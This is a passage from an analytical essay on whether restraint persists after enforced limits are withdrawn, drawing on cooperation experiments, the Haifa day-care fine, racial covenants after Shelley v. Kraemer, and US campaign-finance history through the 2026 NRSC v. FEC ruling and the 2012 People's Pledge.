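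Mizuno and Shimizu preregistered the prediction that formerly punished groups would give less than unpunished ones. A 2009 experiment by Chen, Pillutla and Yao had found this effect, which in theory occurs because players attribute one another's good behaviour to fear of the penalty. In the new experiment, the formerly punished groups instead gave slightly more, although the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13). The 95% confidence interval runs from just below the unpunished groups to well above them. Any lasting harm from the withdrawn penalty is therefore probably small, but the experiment doesn't establish a lasting benefit.

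Mekvabishvili (2023), in *Weak and Strong Formal Institutions in Resolving Social Dilemmas*, tested whether a stronger sanction has a larger effect after it is withdrawn. About 185 people in Georgia played a similar game, in which each point given returned 0.375 points to the giver. For the first ten rounds, a computer inspected players with a probability of 90%. It fined 90% of the players it caught keeping points in the strong version and 10% in the weak version. The fine was two points for each point kept.

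Under the strong sanction, keeping a point saved a player 0.625 points but added 1.62 points in expected fines. Under the weak sanction, the expected fine was only 0.18 points, so keeping the point still left the player better off. Players still contributed an average of 16.5 out of 20 points under the weak sanction, compared with 18.4 under the strong one. Over the ten rounds after the sanctions ended, average contributions fell to 8.6 among players who had faced the strong sanction and 9.3 among those who had faced the weak one, so the stronger sanction did not lead to more cooperation once it was removed.

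The computer never fined anyone in the weak version. The averages imply that players held something back more than 100 times, and a 9% chance of a fine each time should have produced several fines. The penalty may not have worked as the paper describes. If it didn't, inspection and an empty threat kept contributions high.

Mekvabishvili concludes that both sanctions crowded out people's own willingness to cooperate, because a control group without sanctions gave more, averaging 14.1 points. But the control group played only ten rounds, so this compares its first ten rounds with the other groups' second ten. People usually give less as these games go on, which may explain some of the gap. Also, 88% of the people who had given at least half their points in eight or more of the ten rounds under the strong sanction still gave at least half in the first round without it.

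*Short- & long-term effects of monetary and non-monetary incentives to cooperate* (Lefebvre and Stenger, 2020) reports both comparisons. In the experiment, 200 people in Strasbourg played 30 rounds in groups of four, with a return of 0.4 points for each point given. In some groups, players could pay to fine one another during the first 15 rounds. These groups gave an average of 15.1 points out of 20 with the fines and 8.9 afterwards. The 8.9 points were well above the 3.0 that groups without fines gave in the same later rounds, but not significantly different from the 7.3 those groups gave in their first 15 rounds. The end of the fines may have given players a fresh start, after which cooperation declined in the usual way.

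Other groups in Strasbourg could reward each other instead of imposing fines. They gave 7.5 points after monetary rewards ended and 8.2 after rewards that only expressed approval ended. Players who had received many rewards tended to give more afterwards, while those who had received many fines tended to give less. The effect also outlasted the rewards when Lefebvre and Stenger changed the reward period to 10 or 20 rounds. But the whole experiment took about 80 minutes, so it provides little evidence about rules that people have lived under for decades.

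### When disapproval has to replace a fine

After a court removes a legal penalty, people can still criticise those who stop holding back. A 2015 experiment in Montpellier tested whether criticism works as well after a penalty has been introduced and then removed. The 156 participants played a linear game in groups of four for 30 rounds, each with 20 points to give or keep per round. After ten rounds without any sanction, members of some groups could send each other disapproval points, which were free to send and did not reduce the recipient's earnings. Other groups could do the same, but a computer also deducted 0.3 points for every point a player kept. The deduction was too small to make giving profitable. If the other three players gave everything, the fourth earned 38 points by giving nothing and 32 by giving everything.

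After round 20, the deduction ended but players could still express disapproval. In rounds 21 to 30, groups that had faced the deduction gave an average of 3.8 points, while groups that had only ever been able to express disapproval gave 9.3. Because both averages come from the same rounds, this comparison avoids the problem with the Georgian experiment.

After the deduction ended, groups that had faced it sent more disapproval points than the others, but their low contributors no longer responded by giving more, whereas those in groups that had never had the deduction did. The experimenters suggest that low contributors took the end of the deduction as a sign that no authority backed the critics any more. This is a conjecture, because they did not measure what players believed. The 39 groups were also spread across several sequences of rules, which leaves few in each comparison. Even so,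 this experiment provides better evidence of crowding out than either of the other linear experiments with central punishment.

### Why the results differ

The table gives average contributions as a percentage of what players could have given. The last two columns show groups that never faced a sanction.

| | During sanctions | After sanctions | Never sanctioned, same later rounds | Never sanctioned, first rounds |
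|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guillen and colleagues, automatic removal | 66% | 57% | 12% | 30% |
| Guillen and colleagues, removal by vote | 64% | 40% | 12% | 30% |
| Mizuno and Shimizu | 71% | 38% | 29% | 43% |
| Mekvabishvili, strong sanction | 92% | 43% | not tested | 70% |
| Mekvabishvili, weak sanction | 82% | 47% | not tested | 70% |
| Lefebvre and Stenger, fines by other players | 76% | 45% | 15% | 37% |

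Researchers disagree partly about which groups to compare. After a sanction ends, players are new to playing without one, like a control group in its first rounds, but they are also tired of the game and near its end, like a control group in its later rounds. The Barcelona groups gave more than the control groups on either comparison, though when Guillen and colleagues compared the voting groups' success rate with that of the control groups in their first seven rounds, the difference was not statistically significant. In Japan and Strasbourg, formerly sanctioned groups gave about as much as new players do.

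The structure of the games may also help explain the results. In the step-level game, a player who trusts the others loses by giving less, so once a group has learned to reach the threshold under the sanction, its members have a selfish reason to continue. In a linear game, the same player gains by giving less in every round. Trust may lead her to give up that gain for a while, but each player who starts giving less makes it harder for the others to keep contributing.

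The results mostly fit this explanation, but it predicts only that cooperation can last in a step-level game. More than half the groups in Barcelona failed to reach the threshold in the last round, and contributions in several of them had dropped to zero or nearly zero. Evidence from the weakest-link game is also mixed. Like the stag hunt, it rewards players for matching one another's effort, so high effort should be able to continue after a bonus ends. According to Lefebvre and Stenger, Brandts and Cooper found in 2006 that cutting the bonus made little difference to later effort, while Hamman, Rick and Weber found in 2007 that effort returned to roughly its level before the bonus.

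The explanation also can't account for the result in Montpellier, where people gave less than others who had played the same linear game for just as long. The experiments differ in many ways besides their payoffs, including whether players knew the sanction would end and whether a computer or other players imposed it. To isolate the effect of the payoffs, researchers would need to randomly assign groups to a step-level or a linear game and keep everything else the same.

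Habit may matter as well, though it is hard to detect in these games. Mekvabishvili describes a 2017 experiment by Stagnaro and colleagues in which people played ten rounds under central punishment and then decided how much money to share in a dictator game, where the recipient has no say. Those who had faced central punishment shared more. They had nothing to gain from the recipient and no partner's behaviour to predict, so expectations can't easily explain their generosity. The habit of cooperating may have carried over into the second game.

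### When a fine becomes a price

The best-known evidence of crowding out comes from day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. In *A Fine is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini followed ten private centres for 20 weeks. The centres closed at 4 p.m., but parents often came late, so a teacher had to stay with their children. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels (just under $3) per child for parents who were at least ten minutes late. Twelve weeks later, they cancelled it without explanation.

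| Late pickups per centre per week | Before the fine | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

According to the popular explanation, parents who used to feel guilty about keeping a teacher waiting felt, once there was a fine, that they were paying for her time, and the guilt didn't come back when the fine was removed. The paper's formal model explains the same figures without assuming that parents' morals changed. The contract with the centre didn't cover late pickups, so parents may have feared that the centre would expel their child if they were late too often. When the centre imposed a small fine instead, they learned that nothing worse was likely to happen, and they still knew this after the fine was cancelled.

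These explanations have different implications for a firm whose regulator loses its powers. If managers have learned from small fines that breaking the rule is acceptable, the firm may cut corners even where customers would never find out. If they have learned only that the regulator is weak, a credible threat of a harsher penalty could still restrain them.

Fines need not have this effect. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, report that late pickups fell by about 40%, from 159 a month to 96, after the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine introduced a fine at its 32 after-school centres in 2013. The town had consulted parents and told them how lateness affected staff. The fine was higher for longer delays and for richer parents, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. Deschamps and Pénin credit these features for the fall, but the town introduced them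 all together, so it's hard to say which mattered. Their figures cover the fine's first year, so we can't tell from them what parents would do without it.

An attempt to repeat the Israeli study as a survey also failed to find the effect. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described a similar day-care centre to people recruited online. Respondents expected less lateness with a fine, and their moral judgements didn't shift in the way the popular explanation implies. Answers about an imaginary centre are weaker evidence than parents' behaviour at real ones. But the original result comes from only six fined centres in part of one city, with four weeks of data after the fine ended, so it's not a safe basis for a general rule.

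The Haifa fine is also an unusual example of a withdrawn limit because it did not restrain parents even while it was in force. It is better evidence of what happens after a token penalty is withdrawn than after a strict law is repealed.

### Fair wages and respect for the law

People may keep to a standard after a rule is withdrawn because the rule changed their idea of what is fair. In *Fairness Perceptions and Reservation Wages*, Falk, Fehr and Zehnder studied this by introducing a minimum wage in a laboratory labour market and then removing it. The minimum raised participants' reservation wages (the lowest pay they would accept), which stayed higher after it was removed. Firms therefore had to pay more than before the minimum was introduced, and removing it affected employment much less than introducing it had.

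The firms in this experiment paid more because workers would have refused the old wage, not because the firms had become more generous. A withdrawn limit can still affect firms that feel no obligation to keep to it, as long as someone who deals with them has come to expect better terms and can refuse worse ones. Workers and customers may be able to refuse, but someone harmed by a product they never chose to buy cannot.

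Laws can also change what people think others will approve of. *Law and Norms* (Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger, 2023) tested this by asking 7,000 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and China about actions that are legal up to some threshold and illegal beyond it. Driving just over the speed limit, for example, is hardly more dangerous than driving just under it, so if people think others would disapprove of it much more strongly, the law itself is probably responsible. The study found that laws can shift norms. An earlier working paper of the same name by Lane and Nosenzo, with about 800 participants, had found that they did so often but not always.

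Neither experiment repealed a law, so neither tested whether the norm would outlast it. Lane and colleagues explain their results by supposing that people care what their actions suggest about their character. On that account, a driver who exceeds the limit appears to disregard both the law and other people's safety. Once the limit is gone, driving at the same speed no longer shows disregard for the law, so disapproval could fade quickly. But people who have come to think of that speed as reckless may continue to think so.

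Funk found in 2007 that turnout fell significantly in some Swiss cantons after they ended the legal duty to vote. The penalty for not voting had been less than a dollar, too little to deter many people, so the law had apparently mattered mainly as a statement that citizens ought to vote.

### Racial covenants after Shelley v. Kraemer

The norms that laws leave behind can be harmful. In the first half of the twentieth century, many white homeowners in American cities signed covenants promising not to sell or rent to black people, and often to other minorities. Developers wrote similar clauses into the deeds of new houses. If an owner broke the promise, neighbours could ask a court to stop the sale or remove the new residents.

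Racial covenants made white owners' promises not to sell to black families enforceable. Keeping such a promise was restraint in the sense used here, because black families had few places to live and would often pay more than white buyers. Without enforcement, an owner could sell to them at the higher price and move away. Covenants solved this collective action problem among white owners while harming the families they shut out.

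In 1945 the Shelleys, a black family, bought a house in St. Louis covered by a 1911 racial covenant. Neighbours sued, and the Missouri Supreme Court ruled against the family. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the US Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to none, with three justices not taking part. It held that racial covenants did not violate the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection as long as the parties kept to them voluntarily, but that state courts violated it by enforcing them. The ruling left the covenants dependent on voluntary compliance. Five years later, in *Barrows v. Jackson*, the Court also barred neighbours from claiming damages from an owner who broke one.

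Covenants continued to influence who lived where. In *Saving the Neighborhood* (2013), the legal scholars Richard Brooks and Carol Rose argue that this was because covenants had always worked partly as signals. A covenant reassured white buyers that their neighbours also wanted to exclude black people, and it warned black families to expect hostility. It could still do both when no court would enforce it.

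Brooks and Rose think that these signals mattered most in loosely knit neighbourhoods. Where residents knew each other well, they could exclude newcomers through social pressure or violence, with or without a covenant. In a new suburb where owners were strangers, each could infer from the covenant what the others were likely to do. The covenant served as a focal point, much as the six-month testing rule might for two firms.

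Other institutions also went on supporting segregation. The Federal Housing Administration, which insured mortgages, had recommended racial covenants in the 1930s. After the ruling, it still insured homes with these covenants unless they had been recorded after February 15, 1950. Until 1950, the code of ethics of the national association of estate agents barred members from bringing people into a neighbourhood if their race would lower property values. An agent who ignored this could lose business, and black families who moved into white areas sometimes faced mobs. Much of what looked like voluntary compliance was therefore still backed by penalties, though courts no longer imposed them.

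This makes it hard to say how much the covenants themselves contributed. A suburb that stayed white after 1948 might have done so because of its covenant or because lenders turned black buyers away. In parts of Chicago, Detroit and St. Louis, covenants failed quickly once courts stopped enforcing them, because demand from black families was strong and some white owners were willing to sell. Speculators sped this up by frightening white owners into selling cheaply and reselling to black buyers at much higher prices. Each sale made the remaining owners more likely to expect further sales and to sell too, as in Granovetter's threshold model.

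The Fair Housing Act of 1968 outlawed racial discrimination in most housing, including discrimination by covenant. Many of the old clauses are still in the property records.

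## What campaigns spent after the Supreme Court struck down limits

After *Buckley*, congressional candidates had no spending limit and no reward for staying under the old one, while presidential candidates could still accept a limit in exchange for public money. Comparing the two groups over the following decades gives some idea of how much restraint depended on that money.

### Congressional campaigns without a ceiling

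The average winner of a House seat spent about $87,000 in 1976, roughly half of what the 1974 Act would have allowed. The table compares later winners' spending with the Act's ceiling, which would have risen each year with consumer prices. The ceiling here is the sum of the limits for the primary and general elections and the extra allowance for fundraising costs.

| | Average spending by House winners | Old ceiling, adjusted for prices | Spending divided by ceiling |
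|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | $87,000 | $183,000 | 0.5 |
| 2000 | $840,000 | $567,000 | 1.5 |
| 2020 | $2.4 million | $871,000 | 2.8 |

The winners of 1976 spent well below the limit Congress had set because campaigns were cheap. Once campaigns became more expensive, the average winner spent more than that. Some candidates may have held back out of principle, which averages can't show, but the old limit clearly didn't become a norm. Senate winners' average spending rose even faster, from about $600,000 in 1976 to about $27 million in 2020, though the Senate average depends a lot on which states are voting.

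The gap between campaign money and the 1974 limits has kept growing. James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for Senate in Texas, raised about $60 million between July and September 2026, according to KJZZ's *Democrats — and Elon Musk — continue to dominate midterm campaign fundraising* (2026). The 1974 Act would have let a Senate candidate spend 20 cents per adult in the state, adjusted for inflation, plus another 20% for fundraising. Even in California, the most populous state, that limit would now be about $49 million for the whole campaign.

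### How presidential public financing works

The public money comes from taxpayers who tick a box on their income tax return. Each tick moves $3 of tax (originally $1) into a campaign fund without changing what the taxpayer owes. The Congressional Research Service's *Public Financing of Presidential Campaigns* (2014) explains how candidates can draw on the fund in the primaries and again in the general election.

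To receive matching funds, a presidential primary candidate must first raise at least $5,000 in each of 20 states, in contributions of no more than $250 each. She then signs a letter of agreement, which the FEC's *Establishing eligibility to receive presidential primary matching fund payments* describes as a contract with the government. In the letter, she agrees to a cap on her total primary spending. Congress set the cap at $10 million in 1974, and it rises with consumer prices. By 2008 it was about $42 million, plus about $14 million for fundraising, legal and accounting costs. She must also keep within a separate cap for each state and spend no more than $50,000 of her own money.

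In return, the government matches the first $250 of each person's contributions, so a $1,000 gift brings a candidate only $250 more. Matching payments can reach half the national spending cap, so a candidate could receive at most about $21 million in 2008.

A major-party nominee makes a separate choice for the general election. She can take a single grant, set at $20 million in 1974 dollars, if she agrees to spend no more than the grant and to refuse private contributions, except some for legal and administrative costs. The grant had grown to $84.1 million by 2008 and $123.5 million by 2024, according to the FEC's *Receiving a public funding grant for the general election*.

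If an FEC audit shows that a publicly funded campaign overspent at either stage, the campaign must repay an appropriate amount to the Treasury.

Whether a candidate gains by accepting public matching funds depends mainly on how much she could raise without them. Suppose a candidate in the 2008 primaries could raise $15 million, all in gifts of $250 or less. Matching would double her money to $30 million, still well below the spending cap. A candidate who could raise $100 million would have to leave over $40 million unspent, so she would do better to decline the funds.

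The Congressional Research Service points out that even a low spending cap may satisfy both candidates if both accept it, because neither can outspend the other. But a candidate who expects her opponent to refuse has much less reason to accept.

### Two decades inside the system

Almost every serious presidential candidate accepted public funding at first. Every major-party nominee used matching funds in the primaries from 1976 to 1996 and took the general-election grant from 1976 to 2004, according to the *Fact Sheet on the Presidential Public Financing System* by Democracy 21, an advocacy group. The few candidates who declined public funding in those early decades were mostly rich people paying for their own campaigns.

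Between 1976 and 2000, average spending by House winners rose almost tenfold. The general-election grant for presidential nominees, which also set the limit on their spending, only about tripled, from $21.8 million to $67.6 million, in line with prices. The public funding system seems to have restrained presidential candidates for a long time.

However, presidential candidates faced a somewhat different temptation, because the 1974 Act's contribution cap, which *Buckley* upheld, stopped them from collecting more than $1,000 from any one donor. The grant saved nominees from having to find many thousands of donors in the few months before the election. Much of the money that candidates couldn't take also went elsewhere. Hasen (2008) notes in *The Collapse of the Public Financing System for U.S. Presidential Campaigns* that publicly funded nominees asked donors to give to their party instead,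 which he calls a major circumvention of the system.

George W. Bush was the first successful candidate for president to turn down matching funds, in the 2000 primaries. He still took the grant that autumn. His Democratic opponent, Al Gore, accepted public money at both stages, but four years later John Kerry joined Bush in refusing it for the primaries. The table uses Hasen's figures to show what they and the leading Democrats of 2008 raised privately. The 2008 figures run only to April. The caps exclude the extra allowance for fundraising and similar costs.

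| | Primary cap | Private money raised | Money raised divided by cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush, 2004 | $37 million | $258 million | 7.0 |
| Kerry, 2004 | $37 million | $241 million | 6.5 |
| Obama, 2008 | $42 million | $190 million | 4.5 |
| Clinton, 2008 | $42 million | $151 million | 3.6 |

Hasen writes that by 2008 only weak candidates who were struggling to raise money, such as John Edwards, were still entering the primary system. The spending cap was hardly a sacrifice for such candidates. A programme that offers everyone the same terms for limiting their spending will tend to attract those who have the least to give up.

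John McCain, the Republican nominee in 2008, first said he would not take matching funds, then applied for them when his campaign was close to collapse in the summer of 2007. After it recovered, he wrote to the FEC to withdraw. The commission's chairman replied that McCain needed its approval, and that it also had to consider whether he had used the prospect of public money as collateral for a bank loan. McCain argued that he was free to withdraw because he had not yet received any payments, and he later exceeded the spending cap.

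The FEC couldn't settle the dispute because a Senate fight over nominations had left it without enough members to vote. The Democrats had to ask a court for permission to sue McCain themselves. The commission approved his withdrawal in August 2008, long after the primaries had ended. For several months, he had been spending beyond a cap that might have been legally binding but that the FEC couldn't enforce.

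### Obama's promise

In February 2007, Barack Obama proposed that both nominees agree to return any private money they had raised for the general election and take the public grant. The FEC ruled that this was legal, and John McCain promised to take part if he won the Republican nomination.

The Midwest Democracy Network later asked the candidates whether they would use public financing if their major opponents also agreed to give up private money. Obama answered yes, and added that he would "aggressively pursue an agreement with the Republican nominee". McCain had already offered to give up private money, which was Obama's condition.

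By April 2008, Obama was attaching further conditions. The candidates would have to discourage cheating by their supporters, refuse to help outside groups raise money, and limit their parties' involvement. They might also have to agree on what McCain could spend while the Democrats were still choosing their nominee. In June Obama announced that he would not take the grant, which McCain accepted. Obama was the first major-party nominee to refuse public money altogether.

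Some of Obama's new conditions were sensible. A cap on candidates' spending does little if their parties and allied outside groups can spend without limit on their behalf, and in 2012 two Senate candidates in Massachusetts made a pact that covered outside groups, the People's Pledge. McCain could also begin campaigning against the Democrats while Obama was still spending money to beat Clinton. But party and outside spending were already familiar problems when Obama made his original promise, and the biggest change by the spring of 2008 was in how much he could raise.

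### Broken promises or outdated caps

Hasen, a specialist in election law, wrote in April 2008, before Obama's final decision on whether to take the public grant. He thought McCain and Obama were each trying to have it both ways, but he mostly blamed Congress for failing to keep the public system competitive. Taking the grant would probably have cut Obama's general election funds by half or more, and Hasen thought accepting it would be politically irrational.

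Congress had protected the caps against ordinary inflation, so by 2008 the $10 million primary cap and the $20 million grant were both about 4.2 times their 1974 dollar amounts. But the matching limit stayed at $250, which by 2008 was worth only about $60 in 1974 dollars. In 2002 Congress also made private money more attractive by doubling the most an individual could give, from $1,000 to $2,000, while leaving the match unchanged. As a result, the match on the largest possible gift fell from 25% of the gift to 12.5% in 2004.

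That supports Hasen, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Bush had already left the primary system in 2000, when the old $1,000 limit was still in force. Obama had also found a much cheaper way to raise money. People who gave $200 or less, many of them online, had contributed over $76 million, about 41% of his donations. In September 2008 his campaign raised about $150 million, nearly twice the grant for the whole general election. Even if Congress had doubled the grant, he would probably still have done better to refuse it.

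To keep Bush in the 2004 primary system, Congress would have had to raise the cap about sevenfold, and a cap that high would have restrained almost no one. Reformers seem to have reached the same conclusion. H.R. 270, a bill introduced in the House in 2013, was an attempt to save public financing by dropping the spending limits that candidates had to accept in exchange for it. The bill would have given a primary candidate up to $100 million in public money and a nominee up to $150 million, on the sole condition that they accept smaller contributions from each donor.

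Larger payments would also have needed a new source of money. The share of taxpayers who ticked the box fell from 28.7% in 1980 to about 6% by the early 2010s. The fund ran short in 1996 and 2000, and it avoided a serious shortfall in 2004 partly because Bush and Kerry didn't ask for matching money.

The complaint that the candidates broke faith is still fair in Obama's case. He had promised to seek an agreement if his opponent was willing, and his opponent was. Hasen's argument explains why Obama had so much to gain by breaking this promise, but most broken promises can be explained by what the person stood to gain. The argument also suggests that a rival can't rely on such a promise. Obama made his before he knew he could raise twice as much as the grant, and it lasted until he found out. The reversal may have damaged his reputation, but he still won the election.

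Neither Obama nor Mitt Romney took public money in 2012, though three minor candidates shared about $1.4 million in matching funds. The major-party nominees also refused the general-election grant in 2016, 2020 and 2024, so McCain remains the last to have accepted it. The 2024 grant was only about twice what Talarico later raised in three months for a Senate seat.

### Vermont, Arizona and Maine

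Vermont tried mandatory spending caps again in 1997. Its law let a candidate for governor spend $300,000 over a two-year election cycle, and set somewhat lower caps for incumbents than for their challengers. In *Randall v. Sorrell* (2006), the Supreme Court struck down these caps and the state's unusually low contribution limits. In 2016, both major candidates for governor spent more than $1 million, over twice the old cap adjusted for inflation.

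As with *Buckley*, we can't learn much from Vermont's later campaign spending about whether candidates go on respecting a limit they are used to. A federal trial court blocked the state's spending caps in 2000, before Vermont had held a general election under them.

Arizona and Maine are more useful cases because their candidates had several elections to get used to a spending cap. Both states gave public grants to candidates for state office who agreed to limit their spending, and promised them extra money if a privately funded opponent or an outside group spent more than the original grant. Arizona gave the publicly funded candidate roughly one dollar for each dollar spent above that level, until she had received three times her original grant. A candidate could therefore accept the cap without worrying too much about being outspent.

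In *Arizona Free Enterprise Club's Freedom Club PAC v. Bennett* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down these extra payments by five votes to four. The majority thought the payments burdened the speech of privately funded candidates, because their spending could trigger payments to their opponents. States could still offer the original grants to candidates who accepted a spending cap, so those candidates lost only the extra money that helped them compete with a richer opponent.

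After the ruling, many candidates stopped taking part in public financing. In Maine, the share of legislative candidates using public money fell from about four in five in 2008 to under two-thirds in 2012 and about half in 2014. In Arizona, publicly funded candidates went from a majority to a minority. The ruling may not be the only cause, because *Citizens United* had already made it riskier in any state to run a campaign with capped spending.

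In 2015 Maine's voters approved a new way for candidates to earn extra grants, by collecting more small contributions, and participation recovered somewhat the following year. Maine's system has lasted much better than the presidential one. A state legislative race is cheap enough that a modest grant can pay for most of it, so a candidate who accepts a cap gives up much less than a presidential nominee would.

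### Party committees after NRSC v. FEC

Party committees had worked under caps on coordinated spending since the 1970s, so they had far more time than the candidates of 1976 to form a habit of restraint. The Supreme Court upheld these caps in 2001 but overruled that decision in June 2026 in *NRSC v. FEC*, a case brought by the Republicans' Senate committee (the NRSC). The FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026) explains that the majority now accepts such limits only as a way to prevent the exchange of contributions for official action. The majority thought contribution limits, disclosure and a rule against passing gifts to a candidate through the party already dealt with that danger.

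Party committees exceeded the old caps almost immediately. Kruzel (2026) reported on their July to September filings for Reuters in *Republicans fly past former spending caps nixed by US Supreme Court*. The Republicans' congressional committees spent about $137 million in coordination with candidates, over $126 million of it above the caps. The Democrats spent about $55 million, over $46 million of it above the caps. Together they spent nearly eight times as much as in the same months of 2022, when the caps still applied.

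In Ohio's Senate race, the old cap would have been $1.2 million for each party, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Supreme Court Is Shaping the Midterm Elections* (2026). By the end of September, the Republican committee had spent $23 million in coordination with Senator Jon Husted, and the Democratic committee had spent $5.7 million in coordination with his challenger, Sherrod Brown.

The caps for House races were even lower. Political Wire's *House GOP Spending $100 Million On Coordinated Ads* (2026) cites an aide to the Republicans' House committee, who told the Washington Sun that the committee was on track to spend over $100 million on coordinated advertising by election day. Under the old caps, the committee could not have spent even $60 million if it had used its full allowance in all 435 districts and every state party had transferred its allowance to the committee.

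Republican committees had sued to remove the caps, so nobody would have expected them to hold back. But Democratic committees had urged the Court to keep the caps, CBS News reported, and on the day of the ruling they and the party's national committee called the limit a key safeguard against corruption (DNC, 2026). They still spent several times what the limit would have allowed.

Holding back alone might have lost the Democrats seats, so their spending wasn't necessarily hypocritical. The timing might suggest that they were responding to the Republicans. Kruzel reported in *Republican coordinated campaign spending surges after US Supreme Court ruling* (2026) that the Democrats spent only about $6 million in July and August, against nearly $56 million by the Republicans. In September the Democrats spent about $49 million.

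But September was also the first month in which party committees qualified for the discounted advertising rates that candidates get. The NRSC said in a memo that coordinated advertisements at these rates had historically been 3 to 13 times cheaper than those of outside groups. Republican spending also jumped in September, to about $81 million. The Democrats had less money, too, so they may have been saving it until it would buy more advertising. It is unclear from the totals which explanation is right, but all of them make a lasting habit of staying within the caps unlikely.

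Some of the new spending may have replaced spending the parties would have done anyway. Before the ruling, they could already spend unlimited amounts as long as they didn't coordinate with the candidate, and in 2024 the Democrats spent about $118.6 million that way and the Republicans about $58.6 million. On the day of the ruling, the NRSC announced that it was closing its traditional unit for independent advertising and moving some of the work into coordinated spending, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Coordinated Party Expenditures* (2026). The old caps may therefore have limited coordination between parties and candidates more than they limited how much the parties spent.

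## Spending pacts between rival candidates

When the Supreme Court removed the caps on coordinated spending in 2026, neither party had assurance that the other would hold back. Rival candidates can give each other that assurance by signing a pact, since the First Amendment restricts governments and not private agreements. In 1996 Senator John Kerry and Governor William Weld of Massachusetts, rivals for Kerry's seat, agreed to spend no more than $6.9 million each. Each could spend at most $5 million of that on advertising and use at most $500,000 of his own money. Spending by outside groups counted against the limits.

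Weeks before the election, each side accused the other of exceeding the cap, and the agreement failed. Sitaraman (2014) points out in *Contracting Around Citizens United* that it had no penalty for breaches, and that neither did a 1998 agreement between Russ Feingold and Mark Neumann, who were running for the Senate in Wisconsin. Rivals also have difficulty checking a cap on total spending during a campaign, particularly if they disagree about which outside spending counts.

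### The People's Pledge

In 2012 another pair of Massachusetts Senate candidates, the Republican incumbent Scott Brown and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren, made a pact that did include a penalty. According to *Warren, Brown's pledge on third-party ads holds* (Bierman, 2012), outside groups had already spent about $3 million on advertisements against Brown and more than $1.6 million against Warren. After *Citizens United*, Congress could do little to limit this spending.

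That January, Brown and Warren signed an agreement called the People's Pledge, which Blue Mass Group (2012), a political blog, published in full. If an outside group advertised on television, radio or the internet for one candidate or against the other, the candidate who benefited had to give half the cost to a charity of the opponent's choice. The candidate had to pay within three days of learning who had bought the advertisements and what they cost. The pledge covered party committees as well as super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. It did not limit what the candidates could spend, and it did not cover direct mail, telephone calls or canvassing.

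### How a penalty on the candidate deters the group

Because outside groups had not signed the pact, Brown and Warren could not fine them and could only make a group's help expensive for the candidate it supported. In a joint letter, they warned the groups that "your spending will damage the candidate you intend to help".

Outside advertising could still help a candidate under the pledge. Sitaraman, who was Warren's policy director when the campaigns drafted it, gives the example of a candidate with $2 million for television who receives another $1 million of advertising from an outside group. After paying $500,000 to charity, she has $1.5 million of her own and the group's $1 million, for a total of $2.5 million. The group has helped her half as much as it would have without the pledge. A penalty of 100% would cancel the benefit.

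However, a dollar spent by an outside group usually helps a candidate less than a dollar she spends herself. The group can't fit its message to the campaign's strategy, and close to an election it pays much more for airtime. If it pays more than twice the candidate's rate, a 50% penalty leaves her worse off. According to the NRSC's 2026 memo, outside groups pay 3 to 13 times as much as candidates. At 3 times, a group's $1 million buys airtime the candidate could have bought for about $333,000, and the penalty costs her $500,000. The gap may have been smaller in Massachusetts in 2012, but if it was similar, outside advertising in the last weeks would have hurt the candidate it was meant to help.

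The discount can't explain why groups also stayed away in the spring, before candidates qualified for it. One reason may be that they expected the other side's groups to respond. The League of Conservation Voters had spent about $2 million attacking Brown before the pledge. One of its officials told Bierman that the League did not intend to break the pledge, but that "the floodgates may open up on the other side". A group that mainly wants its candidate to win gains little from advertisements that bring opposing groups back into the race.

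If a group advertises anyway, the candidate who benefits saves money by refusing to pay, but she breaks a promise she made months earlier, and her opponent will tell voters. Sitaraman thinks this bad publicity is the main thing holding such a pact together. A lawsuit would probably not end until after the election, when the winner no longer needs it and the loser gains little from making her rival pay a charity. In practice, the People's Pledge was a pledge with a self-imposed penalty, and voters had to punish anyone who didn't pay, even though it looks like a contract.

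The opponent has a strong incentive to look for violations, because each one costs the other campaign money. Television advertising is also easy to detect, because stations keep public logs of who has bought airtime and their sales representatives often tell campaigns even sooner. The pledge therefore avoided the long detection delays that, in theory, make restraint harder to sustain.

A candidate who broke the pledge in October could lose votes for it in November, so both candidates had a reason to keep it until the end of the campaign. This reason mattered because, in theory, cooperation should unravel when both sides know which round is the last, as they do in an election. A candidate who was already losing badly would have had less to fear from voters, but the polls stayed close for months, so neither Brown nor Warren was in that position for most of the race.

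### Two small violations

In early March 2012, a small group called the Coalition of Americans for Political Equality ran online advertisements for Brown. His campaign asked it to stop and agreed to pay the penalty. Sitaraman puts the amount at $327, while Bierman reports a cheque for $1,000. Later that month the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbies for the oil industry, ran advertisements supporting Brown's position on oil taxes. Brown's campaign argued that the pledge did not cover issue advertisements, but after pressure from Warren it gave $34,545 to charity and agreed that the pledge would cover them in future.

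In August a super PAC called Friends of Traditional Banking considered advertising against Warren. She wrote to tell it about the pledge, and it stayed out of the race. Crossroads GPS, a group founded by the Republican strategist Karl Rove, had spent $1.12 million attacking Warren before the pledge. In September it began paying for recorded phone calls to voters, which the pledge did not cover.

Brown kept his word both times, but the payments were very small compared with the $42 million he later said his campaign had spent. If a group had spent $10 million on his behalf, he would have owed $5 million, and he might well have refused to pay. Sitaraman accepts that a campaign would probably break the pact if the penalty threatened to bankrupt it, and that voters might forgive this. We don't know how large a penalty either candidate would have paid, because the groups with enough money to trigger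 a large one didn't broadcast ads.

### Comparing Massachusetts with three other states

Common Cause, an advocacy group that supports the pledge, compared the race with three other competitive 2012 Senate races that had no pact. The table uses the study's figures as reported by the Valley Advocate (2013).

| | Outside groups' share of spending | Money from undisclosed donors |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | 9% | $3.3 million |
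| Ohio | 47% | $14.1 million |
| Virginia | 62% | $19.8 million |
| Wisconsin | 64% | $13.6 million |

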